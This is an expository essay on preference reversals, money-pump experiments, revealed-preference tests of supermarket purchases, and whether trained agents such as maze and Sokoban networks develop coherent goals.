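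Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, brought arbitrage, the practice of profiting from inconsistent prices, into experiments on preference reversals, in which people's choices between bets conflict with the prices they put on them. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put people through cycles of trades that cost them money each time they reversed. When these people met the same bets again, they quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also avoided reversals on bets they hadn't seen before, which suggests they had done more than memorise safe answers to a few questions.

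Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that people's greater consistency carried over from bets on which they could lose money to hypothetical bets for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In later work, Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren found that explaining the money pump with made-up examples had a similar effect, so real losses weren't necessary.

*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reviews these experiments and reports that people became consistent mainly by lowering their prices for the long shots, not by changing their choices. Cherry and Shogren also found that people who had been through a pump put lower prices on unlikely prizes even in lotteries that were not part of a pair of bets. These people may have learned to check their prices against their choices,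 or they may have learned to distrust long shots. Either lesson would stop the pump, but the second could leave someone turning down long shots that she would, on reflection, have liked to play.

The theory allows a gambler to restore consistency by changing either her price or her choice, but in practice she changes her price. A utility function fitted to her original choices should therefore predict her later behaviour better than one fitted to her original prices.

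### Markets that pull prices down

Few people meet a trader who leads them through a cycle of trades, so some economists looked for the same improvement in ordinary markets. James Cox and David Grether had people sell bets in repeated auctions and found that reversals became less lopsided and somewhat less frequent. In these auctions, everyone names the lowest price they would accept, and the person who names the lowest sells at the second-lowest price. The price announced in each round is therefore below what most sellers asked for.

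Loomes and colleagues suspect that this announced price helped make the contradictions disappear. Sellers who are unsure what a bet is worth may treat the price as a hint, even though it has no bearing on their own tastes, and ask for less next time. This can affect a long shot at $16 much more than an almost certain $4, which nobody could reasonably value at much more or much less. A seller's asking price for the long shot can fall from $5 to $3, which removes the contradiction without the seller ever noticing it. Cox and Grether's own data showed sellers moving towards earlier prices.

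Even without such hints, a market corrects only some mistakes. Suppose a long shot is worth $3.20 to a seller, who asks $5. If the market price is $3, she rightly keeps the bet, so nothing prompts her to reconsider. If the price is $4, her mistake costs her 80 cents, but only as a missed gain. Loomes and colleagues designed an experiment to control for the effect of announced prices. The gap between buying and selling prices still shrank as people gained experience, but preference reversal didn't. Visibly losing money in a circle of trades seems to help people learn something beyond what they learn from repeated trading.

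### Asking people to choose between a rule and a choice

A pump puts pressure on people whether or not they accept the principle they are violating. In another kind of experiment, people are told the principle and decide for themselves whether to follow it. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky did this for the independence axiom in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), using problems like the earlier one about the sure million. They gave people an argument for the axiom and an argument against it, then let them choose again. Many people still chose to violate the axiom after reading a clear case for it, which economists who regard such choices as slips have to explain.

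Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found more support for the axioms in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, with payments that gave them a reason to answer honestly, and then had them choose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule the person had accepted, the person could change the choice, drop the rule or leave the conflict as it was. Many people accepted the standard rules, and many revised their choices to fit them.

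The order of events may explain part of the difference. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects endorsed the rule before they saw the conflict, and people don't like to go back on what they have just said. Slovic and Tversky's subjects also had a respectable argument for keeping their choices. But a rule that someone chooses before seeing any lottery is less likely to be an excuse for a choice they have already made.

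Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball used a similar method in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), where students made hypothetical retirement investments. The researchers broke each violation of the axioms into steps small enough to make the conflict obvious, then asked the students to reconsider. On average, the revised choices followed the axioms more closely and were less risk-averse. An adviser who had fitted a utility function to the students' first answers would therefore have recommended safer investments than the students preferred after thinking about it.

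We can't tell whether the 1971 gamblers' revised answers were closer to preferences they already had or were new preferences. The student in the transcript thought 399 points was the wrong price for his long shot and would have been lying if he had named it. If people construct their preferences when asked, then they construct new ones when they reconsider, under better conditions.

### Consistent prices from an arbitrary number

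A person's valuations can also pass every test of consistency and still be arbitrary. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed this in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They asked 55 students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, and to say whether they would buy each of several products at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that they might really have to buy it.

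The digits the students had just written down carry no information about a keyboard, but they strongly affected what the students would pay for one. The fifth of the class with the lowest digits offered about $16 on average for a cordless keyboard and $9 for a cordless trackball, while the fifth with the highest digits offered about $56 and $26. Both groups still valued the keyboard more than the trackball, and a rare wine more than an ordinary one, so the digits shifted their general level of prices but not their ranking of the products.

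A trader couldn't have money-pumped a student who ranked the products sensibly and kept to her prices. A utility function would fit her answers and correctly predict that she would swap a trackball for a keyboard, but it wouldn't predict what she would have paid if she had started from a different number. The experiment therefore separates whether valuations agree with one another from whether they reflect anything lasting about the person, two questions that the argument for utility functions tends to treat as one.

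The effect of a starting number can persist when people state their values in repeated markets, according to work by Ariely's group that Loomes and colleagues cite. The size of the effect is less certain. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012) and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Starting numbers may matter most for goods whose usual price people don't know, and the lottery result is a reason not to attribute the gamblers' reversals to arbitrary numbers.

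### What a reversal costs when nobody is pumping

The psychologists Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argued in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016) that researchers have found little evidence that inconsistency harms people outside the laboratory. Researchers who run experiments on preference reversal count contradictions and usually assume that these are harmful. Arkes and his coauthors prefer to judge a way of deciding by how well it works in the situations where people use it.

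From the start, Lichtenstein and Slovic followed Tversky in holding that nobody can call a shortcut irrational without weighing the harm from its errors against the effort of deciding more carefully. Starting from the prize and adjusting downwards is quick, and it may give results close to the best available in a world that isn't designed to exploit it. Loomes and colleagues add that ordinary people meet an open money pump only in confidence tricks. People probably protect themselves with simple habits, such as ignoring offers from strangers, rather than by making their preferences consistent.

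The gambler's mistake can cost her much less when she receives one random offer than when she faces the trader. Suppose she asks $5 for a long shot that is worth $3 to her, and the offer is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $16. Her mistake matters only if the offer falls between $3 and $5, which happens one time in eight. She then keeps a bet worth $3 that she could have sold for $4 on average. The expected cost is 12.5 cents, a sixteenth of what she loses to the trader in each cycle. If pricing the bet properly would take her several minutes, the shortcut may well be worth it.

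But the same example shows that inconsistency can lose people money even when no trader exploits it. The money-pump experiments are also poor evidence that inconsistency is harmless, because they show only that people soon stop reversing their preferences when they can see themselves losing money. A seller who turns down a good offer doesn't see a loss, and the market experiment by Loomes and colleagues suggests that she may go on making the mistake. Small errors of this kind could matter if repeated over larger sums, such as the price of a house or a pension.

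Gustafsson's defence of money pumps doesn't settle the dispute, since he never claimed that such losses are likely. A lack of recorded losses is also weak evidence by itself, because nobody records the offers people wrongly refuse. To find out whether inconsistent people do worse, researchers need to track what those people buy and own.

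## Household shopping tested against a utility function

Supermarkets record what their customers buy and at what prices, often for years. Economists use these records to test whether a household shops as if it had a utility function. They rely on revealed preference, the idea that someone who buys one basket when another was affordable likes it at least as much as the other. If the other basket was cheaper, they count the purchase as a strict preference, because the shopper could have bought that basket and had money left for something extra.

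Suppose a loaf costs $1 and a cheese $2 in the first week, and the prices are swapped in the second. A shopper buys 1 loaf and 2 cheeses in the first week, and 2 loaves and 1 cheese in the second.

| Basket | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 loaf, 2 cheeses | $5 (bought) | $4 |
| 2 loaves, 1 cheese | $4 | $5 (bought) |

Judging by her purchases, the shopper prefers each of two baskets to the other, which is a cycle. She paid $10 for the two baskets, which held 3 loaves and 3 cheeses in total, and would have paid $8 if she had bought them in the opposite order.

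### Afriat's theorem

No sensible utility function can fit this record, since each basket would need a higher number than the other. In 1967 the economist S. N. Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases fits a well-behaved utility function if and only if it contains no cycle in which the shopper bought each basket when the next was affordable, and bought the last when the first would have cost less. Economists call this condition the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference. "Well-behaved" means that the function gives a higher number to a basket with more in it, and that small changes to a basket change its number only slightly. Without a restriction like this, a function that gave every basket the same number would fit any record.

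The proof shows how to build the function. Suppose another shopper faces the same prices but buys 3 loaves and 1 cheese in the first week, and 1 loaf and 3 cheeses in the second. Each basket cost $5 when she bought it and would have cost $7 in the other week, so there is no cycle. We can define a basket's utility as the lower of its costs at the two weeks' prices, which gives both of her baskets a utility of 5. Any other basket she could have afforded in either week would have cost at most $5 at that week's prices, so its utility is at most 5. She therefore bought a basket with the highest utility she could afford each week. Afriat's general method is similar but gives each week its own weight and starting value. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey, gives the full proof.

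### Measuring the size of a contradiction

The theorem's test is pass or fail, so a small violation counts the same as a large one. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index, which measures how far we must shrink a shopper's budgets before her cycles disappear. The first shopper spent $5 each week, when the other basket would have cost $4. With 90 percent of her budget, or $4.50, she could still have bought the other basket and had money left over, so the cycle remains. With 80 percent, she would have had exactly $4, so neither purchase shows a strict preference and the cycle disappears. Her index is 0.8, which means that some utility function ranks each basket she bought at least as high as anything that cost 80 percent or less of what she paid.

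The money pump index measures how much a trader could take from a shopper, as a share of her spending. Each week he buys the basket she isn't buying for $4, keeps it until the prices change, and sells it to her for the $5 she is then willing to pay. He makes $1 for every $5 she spends, so her index is 20 percent.

The two indices can disagree. Suppose the unchosen basket would have cost $4.90 in one week and $3.10 in the other. The trader still makes $2 in total, so the money pump index stays at 20 percent. But shrinking the budgets by just over 2 percent makes the $4.90 basket unaffordable and breaks the cycle, so the efficiency index rises to 0.98. If that basket had cost exactly $5, the efficiency index would be 1 even though the record would still fail the test. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out this flaw.

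### Supermarket records

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, introduced the second index and applied it to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in an American Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods, partly so that a household that stocked up on coffee one week would not seem to want less of it the next.

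Of the 494 households, 396 had at least one cycle, and all but one of these had a cycle between just two periods. On average, a trader could have taken about 6 percent of a household's spending, or $12.80 from a typical monthly food bill of $213, and few households would have lost more than 10 percent. The trader is imaginary, and Echenique and colleagues took no position on whether real ones exist. The 6 percent is an average over separate cycles and not an estimate of a household's total waste, because the same month can belong to many cycles and adding them up could count the same dollar more than once.

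Twenty-six periods give about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so the original study checked only those of up to four periods. In *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, Kader (2026) found a way to estimate the average over cycles of every length by putting the periods in random orders and checking a manageable set of cycles from each order. The average for the 396 households was 6.07 percent, compared with 6.10 percent for short cycles alone. The middle half of households fell between 3.5 and 8 percent, and the highest was 27.8 percent.

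Some of the cycles may come from errors in the price data. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices because they could see a coupon only when somebody used it. A household that used a coupon to buy the more expensive of two brands may have paid less for it than for the other brand, so a sensible purchase could look like a contradiction. They tested whether pricing errors about as variable as the coupon discounts could explain the cycles, and found no cycle too large to be explained this way. Even with errors only a fifth as variable, they could have ruled out this explanation for only about 5 percent of cycles. But the test is lenient by design, so it doesn't show how many of the cycles were errors.

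Older, poorer, less educated and smaller households had larger cycles. The result for household size is surprising if we expect cycles to come from family members who want different things, as John and David did with their pizza, because a larger family has more people to disagree. However, a larger family's purchases may also average out more.

*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) gives a far higher estimate of waste, at almost half of a household's day-to-day budget on average. Crawford and Pless analysed the 2015 purchases of 1,664 Danish households day by day and barcode by barcode. They did not group purchases by month or type of food because the strong assumptions this requires make it hard to tell whether a result reflects the shoppers or the grouping.

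This figure needs more caution than the 6 percent. Nobody records a price for a product that a household didn't buy that day, so on average 98 percent of the prices were missing, and the result depends on how one handles them. Daily records also make stocking up look like a change of taste, since someone who bought coffee on Monday has little use for more on Tuesday. Crawford and Pless reply that their measure can't reflect only the quirks of such detailed data, because it is related to the shoppers' state of mind. People who said they were stressed or worried about money shopped more consistently than others in similar circumstances. This suggests that the measure captures something about the shoppers, though not necessarily waste. Worried households might, for example, keep less food in the cupboard, so their daily purchases are closer to what they eat.

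### Budgets that don't cross

A household can also pass the test because its budgets made failure impossible. Suppose the shopper has $5 in the first week, as before, but $20 in the second. Anything she spends $20 on in the second week would have cost at least $10 at the first week's prices, so she couldn't have afforded it then. Whatever she buys, her purchases can't form a cycle. A cycle is possible only when the two budgets cross, so that each allows some baskets the other doesn't. In surveys that compare different households, incomes usually vary much more than prices. As a result, few budgets cross, and almost every household passes.

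Even when budgets cross, the test may be easy to pass. With $5 to spend each week, the shopper creates a cycle only if she spends less than a third of her money each week on that week's cheaper food. Someone who divided her money at random would pass eight times in nine.

Researchers therefore simulate shoppers who spend at random within the real households' budgets and count how often they fail the test. If most fail, a real household's pass is evidence that its choices are consistent. Some researchers also subtract the simulated shoppers' average score from the household's score, so that households don't get credit for budgets that make the test easy to pass.

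When Echenique and colleagues ran this simulation, only three or four of the 494 random households failed, compared with 396 real ones. They attribute this to the benchmark, because random spending can come very close to what a utility function predicts, particularly with many products, where the random variations tend to cancel out. Someone who spends a fixed share of her budget on each product buys less of whatever becomes more expensive, and a simple utility function fits that behaviour exactly. A model of clearly irrational shopping would be a better benchmark, but economists haven't agreed on one because there are many ways to be irrational. Still, the comparison suggests that something more systematic than random spending produced the real cycles, and coupons are one possible cause.

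### Consistency and wealth in the Netherlands

In an experiment, researchers can choose budgets that cross often. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) gave 1,182 members of a Dutch online panel 25 choices each. In each choice, participants divided points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one, chosen with equal probability. Points in one account usually cost more than points in the other, and the prices changed at random between choices. Putting everything in the cheaper account gave the highest average payment, while putting equal points in both removed the risk.

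The average efficiency index was 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove every cycle. After adjusting for other characteristics, Choi and colleagues found that people in the highest income group scored 3.3 percentage points higher than those in the lowest, and people with the most education scored 2.6 points higher than those with the least. People aged 65 and over scored 5.1 points lower than those under 35, and women scored 2.4 points lower than men.

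A high score doesn't guarantee good choices. Someone who always put every point in the first account would score a perfect 1, even though this often meant buying the more expensive points for no benefit. To catch such mistakes, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a copy in which the accounts were swapped. Both accounts were equally likely to pay out, so a sensible person should treat them alike, and the combined record should still be consistent. The average score for the combined records fell to 0.733.

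The panel also collected data on wealth, which Choi and colleagues used to compare 517 households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures. They used the score of the person who handled each household's finances. Households with a score one standard deviation higher had about 18 percent more wealth, and other versions of the analysis gave estimates from 15 to 19 percent. Controlling for past income, willingness to take risks, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live barely changed the estimate, but including a short reasoning test lowered it somewhat.

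They interpret this as evidence of a general decision-making ability that helps people both in the experiment and in managing money. But nobody assigned consistency at random, and controls rule out only the explanations they capture. Parents who taught their children to handle money could have raised both the children's scores and their wealth. Managing more money could also make people more consistent by giving them practice at this kind of choice. The estimate is also imprecise. The main analysis left out households with debts larger than their assets, and when the economists included them, the link was only marginally significant.

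If a general ability explained the link, people who are consistent in an experiment should also be consistent when they shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They examined two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases, then gave the customers a two-account version of the task.

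| | Supermarket | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of choices | 24 monthly baskets | 22 |
| No cycles | 15.5% | 28.2% |
| Average efficiency index | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Clearly better than their own shuffled choices | 22.65% | 77.06% |

The average scores were almost equal, but a person's score in one setting did not predict their score in the other. This is evidence against a single general ability, but it is weakened by how much the supermarket scores varied over time. A shopper's supermarket score for one two-year period had a correlation of only 0.11 to 0.19 with the same shopper's score for another, and a measure that varies this much can't be closely related to anything else. The task with two accounts also resembles investing more than it resembles buying vegetables, so it could still measure a narrower skill that affects wealth.

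The last row of the table comes from a stricter check than comparison with random shoppers. Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets but shuffled that person's spending shares among them, so that March's share for meat might be paired with July's prices. They counted people as roughly maximising a utility function only if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled records scored higher than the real one. In the supermarket, fewer than a quarter of people met this standard.

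Chen and colleagues conclude that people choose more randomly in the supermarket, but habit could produce the same result. Someone who spends about the same share of her money on meat every month will score well however we shuffle the months. A utility function fits her purchases, but it may predict them no better than assuming she will divide her money as she did last month.

### Waste and deliberate change

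A cycle in someone's purchases shows waste only if her tastes stayed the same. If the first shopper had guests who loved cheese in the first week, she may have spent her $10 well. Echenique and colleagues looked for such changes in ice cream purchases, which peak in summer, but the contradictions between summer and winter were no larger than those between winter and spring. Chen and colleagues found small seasonal differences. On average, the efficiency index for a shopper's spring and autumn purchases together was 0.012 lower than the index for the less consistent of the two seasons alone. When they split the same months into two groups at random, the drop was 0.009.

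A cycle in the purchases also doesn't prove that the preferences behind them are circular. Suppose the shopper has a preference gap between her two baskets that an extra dollar's worth of food isn't enough to settle. She might pick either basket in either week without going against any preference, but a revealed preference test would still count each purchase as a strict preference and report a cycle. If she doesn't mind which basket comes first, she loses $2 whether her preferences are circular or have a gap. With a gap, though, she would avoid the loss by planning the two weeks together, without reversing any preference.

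These records are even weaker evidence of whether people deliberately resolve their contradictions. The gamblers who had to explain their answers to an interviewer could say whether they had noticed a conflict and what they wanted to do about it, but a supermarket record shows only whether there are cycles. Chen and colleagues found that people who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket, and that in the experiment the average efficiency index rose from 0.967 over the first half of the choices to 0.981 over the second. Practice may have helped, but people can settle into steady habits without noticing that their earlier choices conflicted. To distinguish deliberate correction from habit, researchers could show a random selection of households their own cycles and compare their later purchases with those of households that hadn't seen theirs.

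## A trained agent with two goals

We can't tell from supermarket records how much of a household's apparent waste is real, because we don't know exactly what the household wanted. With an artificial agent, we can choose the goals and the decision rule, then calculate the waste.

An agent stands midway along a corridor, with food *n* steps to the left and water *n* steps to the right. It likes them equally and prefers to arrive sooner. It arrives after *n* steps if it picks one and keeps walking, but it needs *n*² steps on average to reach either if it chooses between them at random at every step. With *n* = 10, that is 100 steps instead of 10.

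The walk takes *n*² steps on average because each step adds an average of 1 to the square of the agent's distance from the middle, and the walk ends when that square reaches *n*². For example, an agent 3 steps out moves to 2 or 4 with equal probability, and the average of 2² and 4² is 10, one more than 3². The same holds at every distance. Even a weak lean towards one side shortens the walk a great deal. With *n* = 10, an agent that steps towards the food 60 percent of the time needs about 48 steps, and one that does so 75 percent of the time needs about 20.

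Suppose the agent needs both food and water, which are at opposite ends of the corridor. Walking to one end and then back along the whole corridor to the other takes 30 steps. An agent with the same two desires that moves at random needs 500 on average, 100 to reach one end and 400 more to reach the other. It takes longer because it keeps changing direction, not because it wants both things, and no opponent is involved.

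Some rules for switching are even worse than chance. *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (Muraven, 2017) describes a system in which progress towards one goal widens the shortfall in another, so the system turns to the second goal and undoes its progress on the first. An agent that always heads for the farther goal would alternate between stepping left and right and never reach either. If it always headed for the closer goal, its first step would bring one goal closer than the other, and it would keep going and reach that goal in *n* steps.

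### Giving every square a value

Planning removes this switching by valuing each situation at the best value reachable from it, minus the cost of getting there. Suppose the food and the water are each worth 10, each step costs 1, and each end is three steps from the middle. The squares next to the ends are then worth 9, the next ones 8, and the middle 7. An agent that always moves to the higher-valued neighbouring square has to break a tie in the middle, but after that it keeps moving in the same direction.

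*Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an essay by Wentworth, uses tables like this to explain one sense in which an agent can be coherent. A table of values is coherent if each entry is consistent with the entries reachable from it. In his example, a player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99, and the score depends only on the final number. On each turn the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, or apply a rule that halves even numbers and turns an odd number into three times itself plus 1. From 23, these moves lead to 25, 22, 23 (unchanged, because it isn't divisible by 5) and 70. The value of holding 23 after five turns must therefore equal the highest value among those four numbers after six turns.

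Suppose an error changes the middle entry in the corridor from 7 to 12. When the agent is one step to the left of the middle, the square ahead is worth 9 and the square behind is worth 12, so it turns back. It will keep stepping away from the middle and back forever. We can find the error without checking the whole table, because the middle should be worth 1 less than its better neighbour, which is worth 8.

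The repair is also local. We replace each entry between the ends with the higher of its two neighbours' values, minus 1, and repeat until nothing changes. The right half of the corridor mirrors the left half shown here.

| | Food | 2 steps left | 1 step left | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the error | 10 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| After round 1 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| After round 2 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
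| After round 3 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| After round 4 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| After round 5 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The error spreads at first, but it shrinks by a point each time it moves to another square, and after five rounds it is gone. In Wentworth's game, the deadline serves the same purpose as the step penalty, because we can fill in the last turn from the scores and calculate each earlier turn from the one after it.

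Computer scientists call the relation between neighbouring entries the Bellman equation, and it is the same whatever the agent wants. If the water were worth only 4, many entries would change but the rule connecting them would not. We can therefore tell that a table is inconsistent without knowing the agent's goals. For example, if each step subtracts 1, the middle can't be worth more than both of its neighbours, whatever the food and the water are worth.

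This test requires us to know what the agent gains or loses along the way. The faulty table would be correct if the first step away from the middle earned 4 points instead of costing 1, and a step back to the middle cost 5. A calculation in the comments on Wentworth's essay shows that suitable rewards along the way can justify any table. Wentworth's conditions rule out tables only for an agent that cares about where it ends up.

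He applies the same idea to agents that have no table by asking whether any coherent table would produce their choices. A policy of trading a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie fits only a table in which all three are worth the same. Similarly, when the agent that moves at random in the corridor is one step from the food, it is as likely to turn back as to arrive, so a table that fits its behaviour must give reaching the food no more value than being two steps away.

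### What training corrects

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. Some methods, such as Q-learning, start with rough estimates of value and correct them as the agent moves around. After each step, the method adds the reward to the best value now available and moves its earlier estimate part of the way towards that total. If the estimate for the middle of the corridor is 12 and the best continuation is worth 7, a method that halves the gap each time will lower the estimate to 9.5, then to 8.25, and so on. This training reduces the inconsistency that makes the agent turn back, without anyone having to notice it.

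The correction reaches only the situations that the agent meets in training and similar ones. Large systems use a neural network instead of the table, and adjusting its estimates for one situation changes its estimates for others, so the mismatches usually shrink without disappearing. Wentworth thinks people learn values in a roughly similar way but can also copy them from one another. Someone who keeps hearing that it is important to spread a certain message may come to value spreading it, even if that serves none of their other goals.

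Because the reward is a single number, a designer who wants the agent to seek both food and water has to add together the points for each. Suppose food earns 10 points, water earns 6, and each step loses 1. An agent that can have only one should choose the water if it is more than 4 steps closer, and otherwise the food. The professor with three contracts had to find a price for rank that he could use in every comparison, whereas the designer has set the relative values of food, water and steps before training begins. An agent that maximised this reward would have no inconsistency to resolve, but a trained network may not end up pursuing the reward its designer wrote down.

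### Pressure to become consistent

Grace's three routes to consistency were self-reform, design or selection, and competition. To illustrate self-reform, she imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the $5 one. If the program wants its user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting money and has a reason of its own to change. An observer could instead suppose that the program wanted exactly this series of purchases.

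Designers can have a reason to change an agent even when the agent has no reason to change. In another of Grace's examples, a machine values red balls more highly on Tuesdays than on other days. It isn't inconsistent, since it may care which day it is. But an owner who has refused to pay $13 for a red ball won't want the machine to pay $15 for one because it is Tuesday. In the corridor, a designer who times the agents will replace the one that wanders, even if that agent doesn't mind wandering. Competition could have the same effect without a designer, since an agent that walks straight to food will usually reach it before one that wanders.

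Udell's essay *Agency and Coherence* describes how selection might favour consistency in an imagined population of replicators with random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Some replicators go round in circles, and others take a wasteful route to a situation. Those whose reflexes don't undo one another reach a given situation more reliably, and they spread if that helps them reproduce. Replicators don't have to detect their own inconsistency or be motivated by the loss, which are two of the conditions that AI Impacts set for self-reform. Once consistent replicators are common, they can also exploit inconsistent ones, which increases the selection pressure. Udell points out that most machine-learning models train alone, so they face only the weaker pressure that exists without this exploitation.

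A commenter on Udell's essay objected that consistency takes computing time. Suppose a careful agent needs 1 unit of time per step, while a hasty one needs 0.99 units but makes an inconsistent move on 1 percent of its steps. If one inconsistent move loses the race, the hasty agent is more likely than not to win any race of up to 68 steps, because its chance of avoiding one for 68 steps is 0.99⁶⁸, or about 50.5 percent.

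How much this matters depends on the consequences of a mistake. In the corridor, a wrong step wastes only the time for that step and another to undo it. Over 10 steps, the hasty agent makes no mistake about nine times in ten and then arrives first, but its average time is about 10.1 units, slightly worse than the careful agent's 10. To be faster on average, it would have to save more than 2 percent of the time per step. Selection might therefore favour the hasty agent if it rewards winning most races, or the careful agent if it rewards finishing quickly on average. The commenter accepted that the calculation no longer applies once consistent agents can exploit the others.

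### Desires that depend on the surroundings

These arguments suggest that training pushes an agent towards one consistent set of goals. The pseudonymous writer DragonGod argues in *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) that learning does not work this way. A strongly coherent system, in DragonGod's sense, maximises a single, unchanging utility function over states of the world. This requires more than having consistent preferences.

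The alternative draws on shard theory, a hypothesis by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. They hold that rewards strengthen particular influences on an agent's decisions, which are most active in surroundings like those where the agent earned the rewards. An agent trained in the corridor might learn to approach food when it sees food and water when it sees water, without learning how much of one to give up for the other.

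DragonGod's main evidence comes from animals. Fear, play and friendship helped the ancestors of today's mammals survive and reproduce, yet mammals seem to value these things for their own sake rather than as a means to having offspring. If selection for one result produced many separate values in animals, training for one reward might do the same in machines. DragonGod presents this as low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on whether systems become more coherent with longer training.

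Desires of this kind needn't be wasteful. An agent that wants water only when it can see some may do very well if it then walks to the water and drinks. It has a problem if the triggers alternate. For example, it might see the water from one side of a bend and the food from the other, and turn round each time it passes the bend.

One commenter suggested that an agent could fix such clashes, at least over things it cares about a lot, without adopting a single utility function for everything, which would mean giving up much of what it now values. DragonGod agreed with most of this, and asked a critic whether he would take a pill that turned him into a maximiser of one simple utility function. Another commenter answered that agents with changeable values could leave themselves as they are and still build a machine that maximises something. A third cited AlphaZero, a program that reliably wins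 at Go without pursuing anything else. AlphaZero shows that training can produce a system that pursues only one goal when the task is a board game with one measure of success, but it is weaker evidence about systems that learn in varied surroundings.

Muraven, a psychologist, sees advantages in having several conflicting goals. People switch goals when they have satisfied one, when something blocks it, when they notice a better opportunity, or when they have suppressed their other goals for a long time. Switching makes them less efficient but stops them from pursuing one goal to excess. If the door to the food were locked, an agent committed to the food would wait there forever, while one that eventually gave up would at least get the water. Muraven also argues that a badly specified goal does less damage when it is one of many. He bases this on research into human self-control and reports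 no tests on a machine. His proposal still has a mechanism that selects one goal at a time and inhibits the rest, so it doesn't support using the agent that chooses afresh at every step.

### Cheese or the corner

Watching an agent often isn't enough to tell whether its desires conflict. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. We would expect different things to happen next, even though neither car is moving. Researchers can look inside a neural network, which is like seeing what is going on inside the car.

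In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, supervised by Turner, studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network received a reward of 10 points for reaching the cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right during training. When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner instead.

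The reward had no term for the corner, so the second goal must have come from how training went. As long as the cheese was always near the corner, an agent drawn to both did no worse, so training had no mismatch to correct. The pressures that Grace and Udell describe can act only on conflicts that make the agent do worse while it is learning, and this conflict appeared afterwards.

Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4 percent of the time using three distances: the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and from the split to the cheese, and the distance along the path from the split to the cheese. The network's destination therefore depended partly on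 the maze.

The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. If an agent had fixed values for cheese and corner, and a fixed penalty per step, only the number of steps should matter, because it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it, much as shard theory would predict. A network that judged path lengths poorly, and used straight-line distance as a rough guide, might behave the same way.

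At one stage of the network's processing, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity marked the position of the cheese. They replaced this activity with activity recorded in other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the split in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place. Setting one of the 32,768 activations at this stage to a high value often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze, although this didn't work for every location. Moving the cheese itself worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network also track its position.

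The researchers could also influence the two goals separately. They recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze, and subtracting that change from its activity made the network less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a similar change for the corner made it more likely to go there, and doing both at once produced both effects. These results fit two partly separate mechanisms better than a single score for each destination. However, subtracting the cheese change had much the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have affected whether the network detected the cheese rather than how strongly it pursued it.

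Because it had two goals, the network sometimes missed the cheese, and in some mazes it reached neither the cheese nor the corner. But an observer who counts only cheese will call every trip to the corner a failure, while an agent that valued both might not. The study didn't examine whether the network would reconcile its goals if it trained on mazes where they conflicted. That experiment would directly test the pressure towards consistency.

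### Plans inside trained networks

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied how a trained network chooses between routes in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Nobody had given the network a model of the game or a procedure for planning.

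Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity, where it would later walk and which way it would push each box. The decoded plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the network first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. It also sometimes changed which box would go to which target. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before acting.

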